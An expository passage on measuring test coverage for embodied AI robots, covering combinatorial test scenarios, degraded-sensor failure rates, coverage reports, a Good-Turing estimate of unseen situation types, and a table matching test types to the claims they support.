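The combinations soon become unmanageable. With 4 postures, 4 directions of approach, 3 colours of clothing, 3 kinds of lighting, 3 loads, 2 floor surfaces and 2 states of the camera lens, there are

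$$4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 1{,}728$$

scenarios for a single encounter. Software testers often settle for including every pair of conditions at least once, which takes only about 20 well-chosen scenarios here. One of them would have a crouching worker in a brown jacket. But if the robot mistakes her for a carton only when the light is also dim, a test of pairs could miss it.

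The state of the sensors belongs on the list too. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots in tests by Robocurve exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27% of trials, and in 88% when the testers blurred the camera images. Running more trials with clear images, however many, would not have revealed this increase.

A useful coverage report would list the conditions and combinations tested, how often each occurs at the intended site, and how severe a failure would be. It would state which safeguards were switched on, because a controller with a protective stop behaves differently from one without it. It would also list untested conditions, such as people on ladders, so that an assessor could exclude them from the operating domain or ask for more tests.

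No list includes the conditions that nobody thought of, but a pilot can give a rough idea of how many are left. Suppose staff sort 10,000 encounters by type and find 50 types that occurred exactly once. A method named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type as

$$\frac{50}{10{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

At 500 encounters a day, the robot would still meet two or three new types of situation daily. This estimate depends on how finely the staff sort the encounters, so they need to fix the categories in advance. A new type is also not necessarily dangerous. An assessor can still learn more about coverage from this estimate than from the total of 10,000.

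Testers have no agreed way to measure any of this. Hou and Gao (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Embodied AI*, list coverage, physical validity and reproducibility among the field's main challenges. Until that changes, a staged level could use each kind of test only for a fairly narrow claim:

| Test | Claim it could support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | The model refuses a stated share of the listed dangerous requests and accepts harmless ones | Other wordings, and all physical movement |
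| Hazard benchmark in a simulated home | The planner notices and deals with the listed hazards during ordinary tasks | People who move, and hazards missing from the list |
| Simulation of the whole task | An update does no worse than the old version in the simulated scenarios | Whether the simulated rates match real ones |
| Hardware in the loop | The electronics respond in time, including after the listed faults | Real brakes, impacts and people |
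| Standardised test on real robots | One system refuses or completes the same instructions more often than another | Other robots, rooms and wordings |
| Controlled physical trials | Forces, stopping distances and recoveries stay within limits for the tested loads and floors | Wear, and people who behave unexpectedly |
| Limited pilot | The robot does its whole job safely at the pilot sites, under the supervision used there | Rare failures, and other sites |
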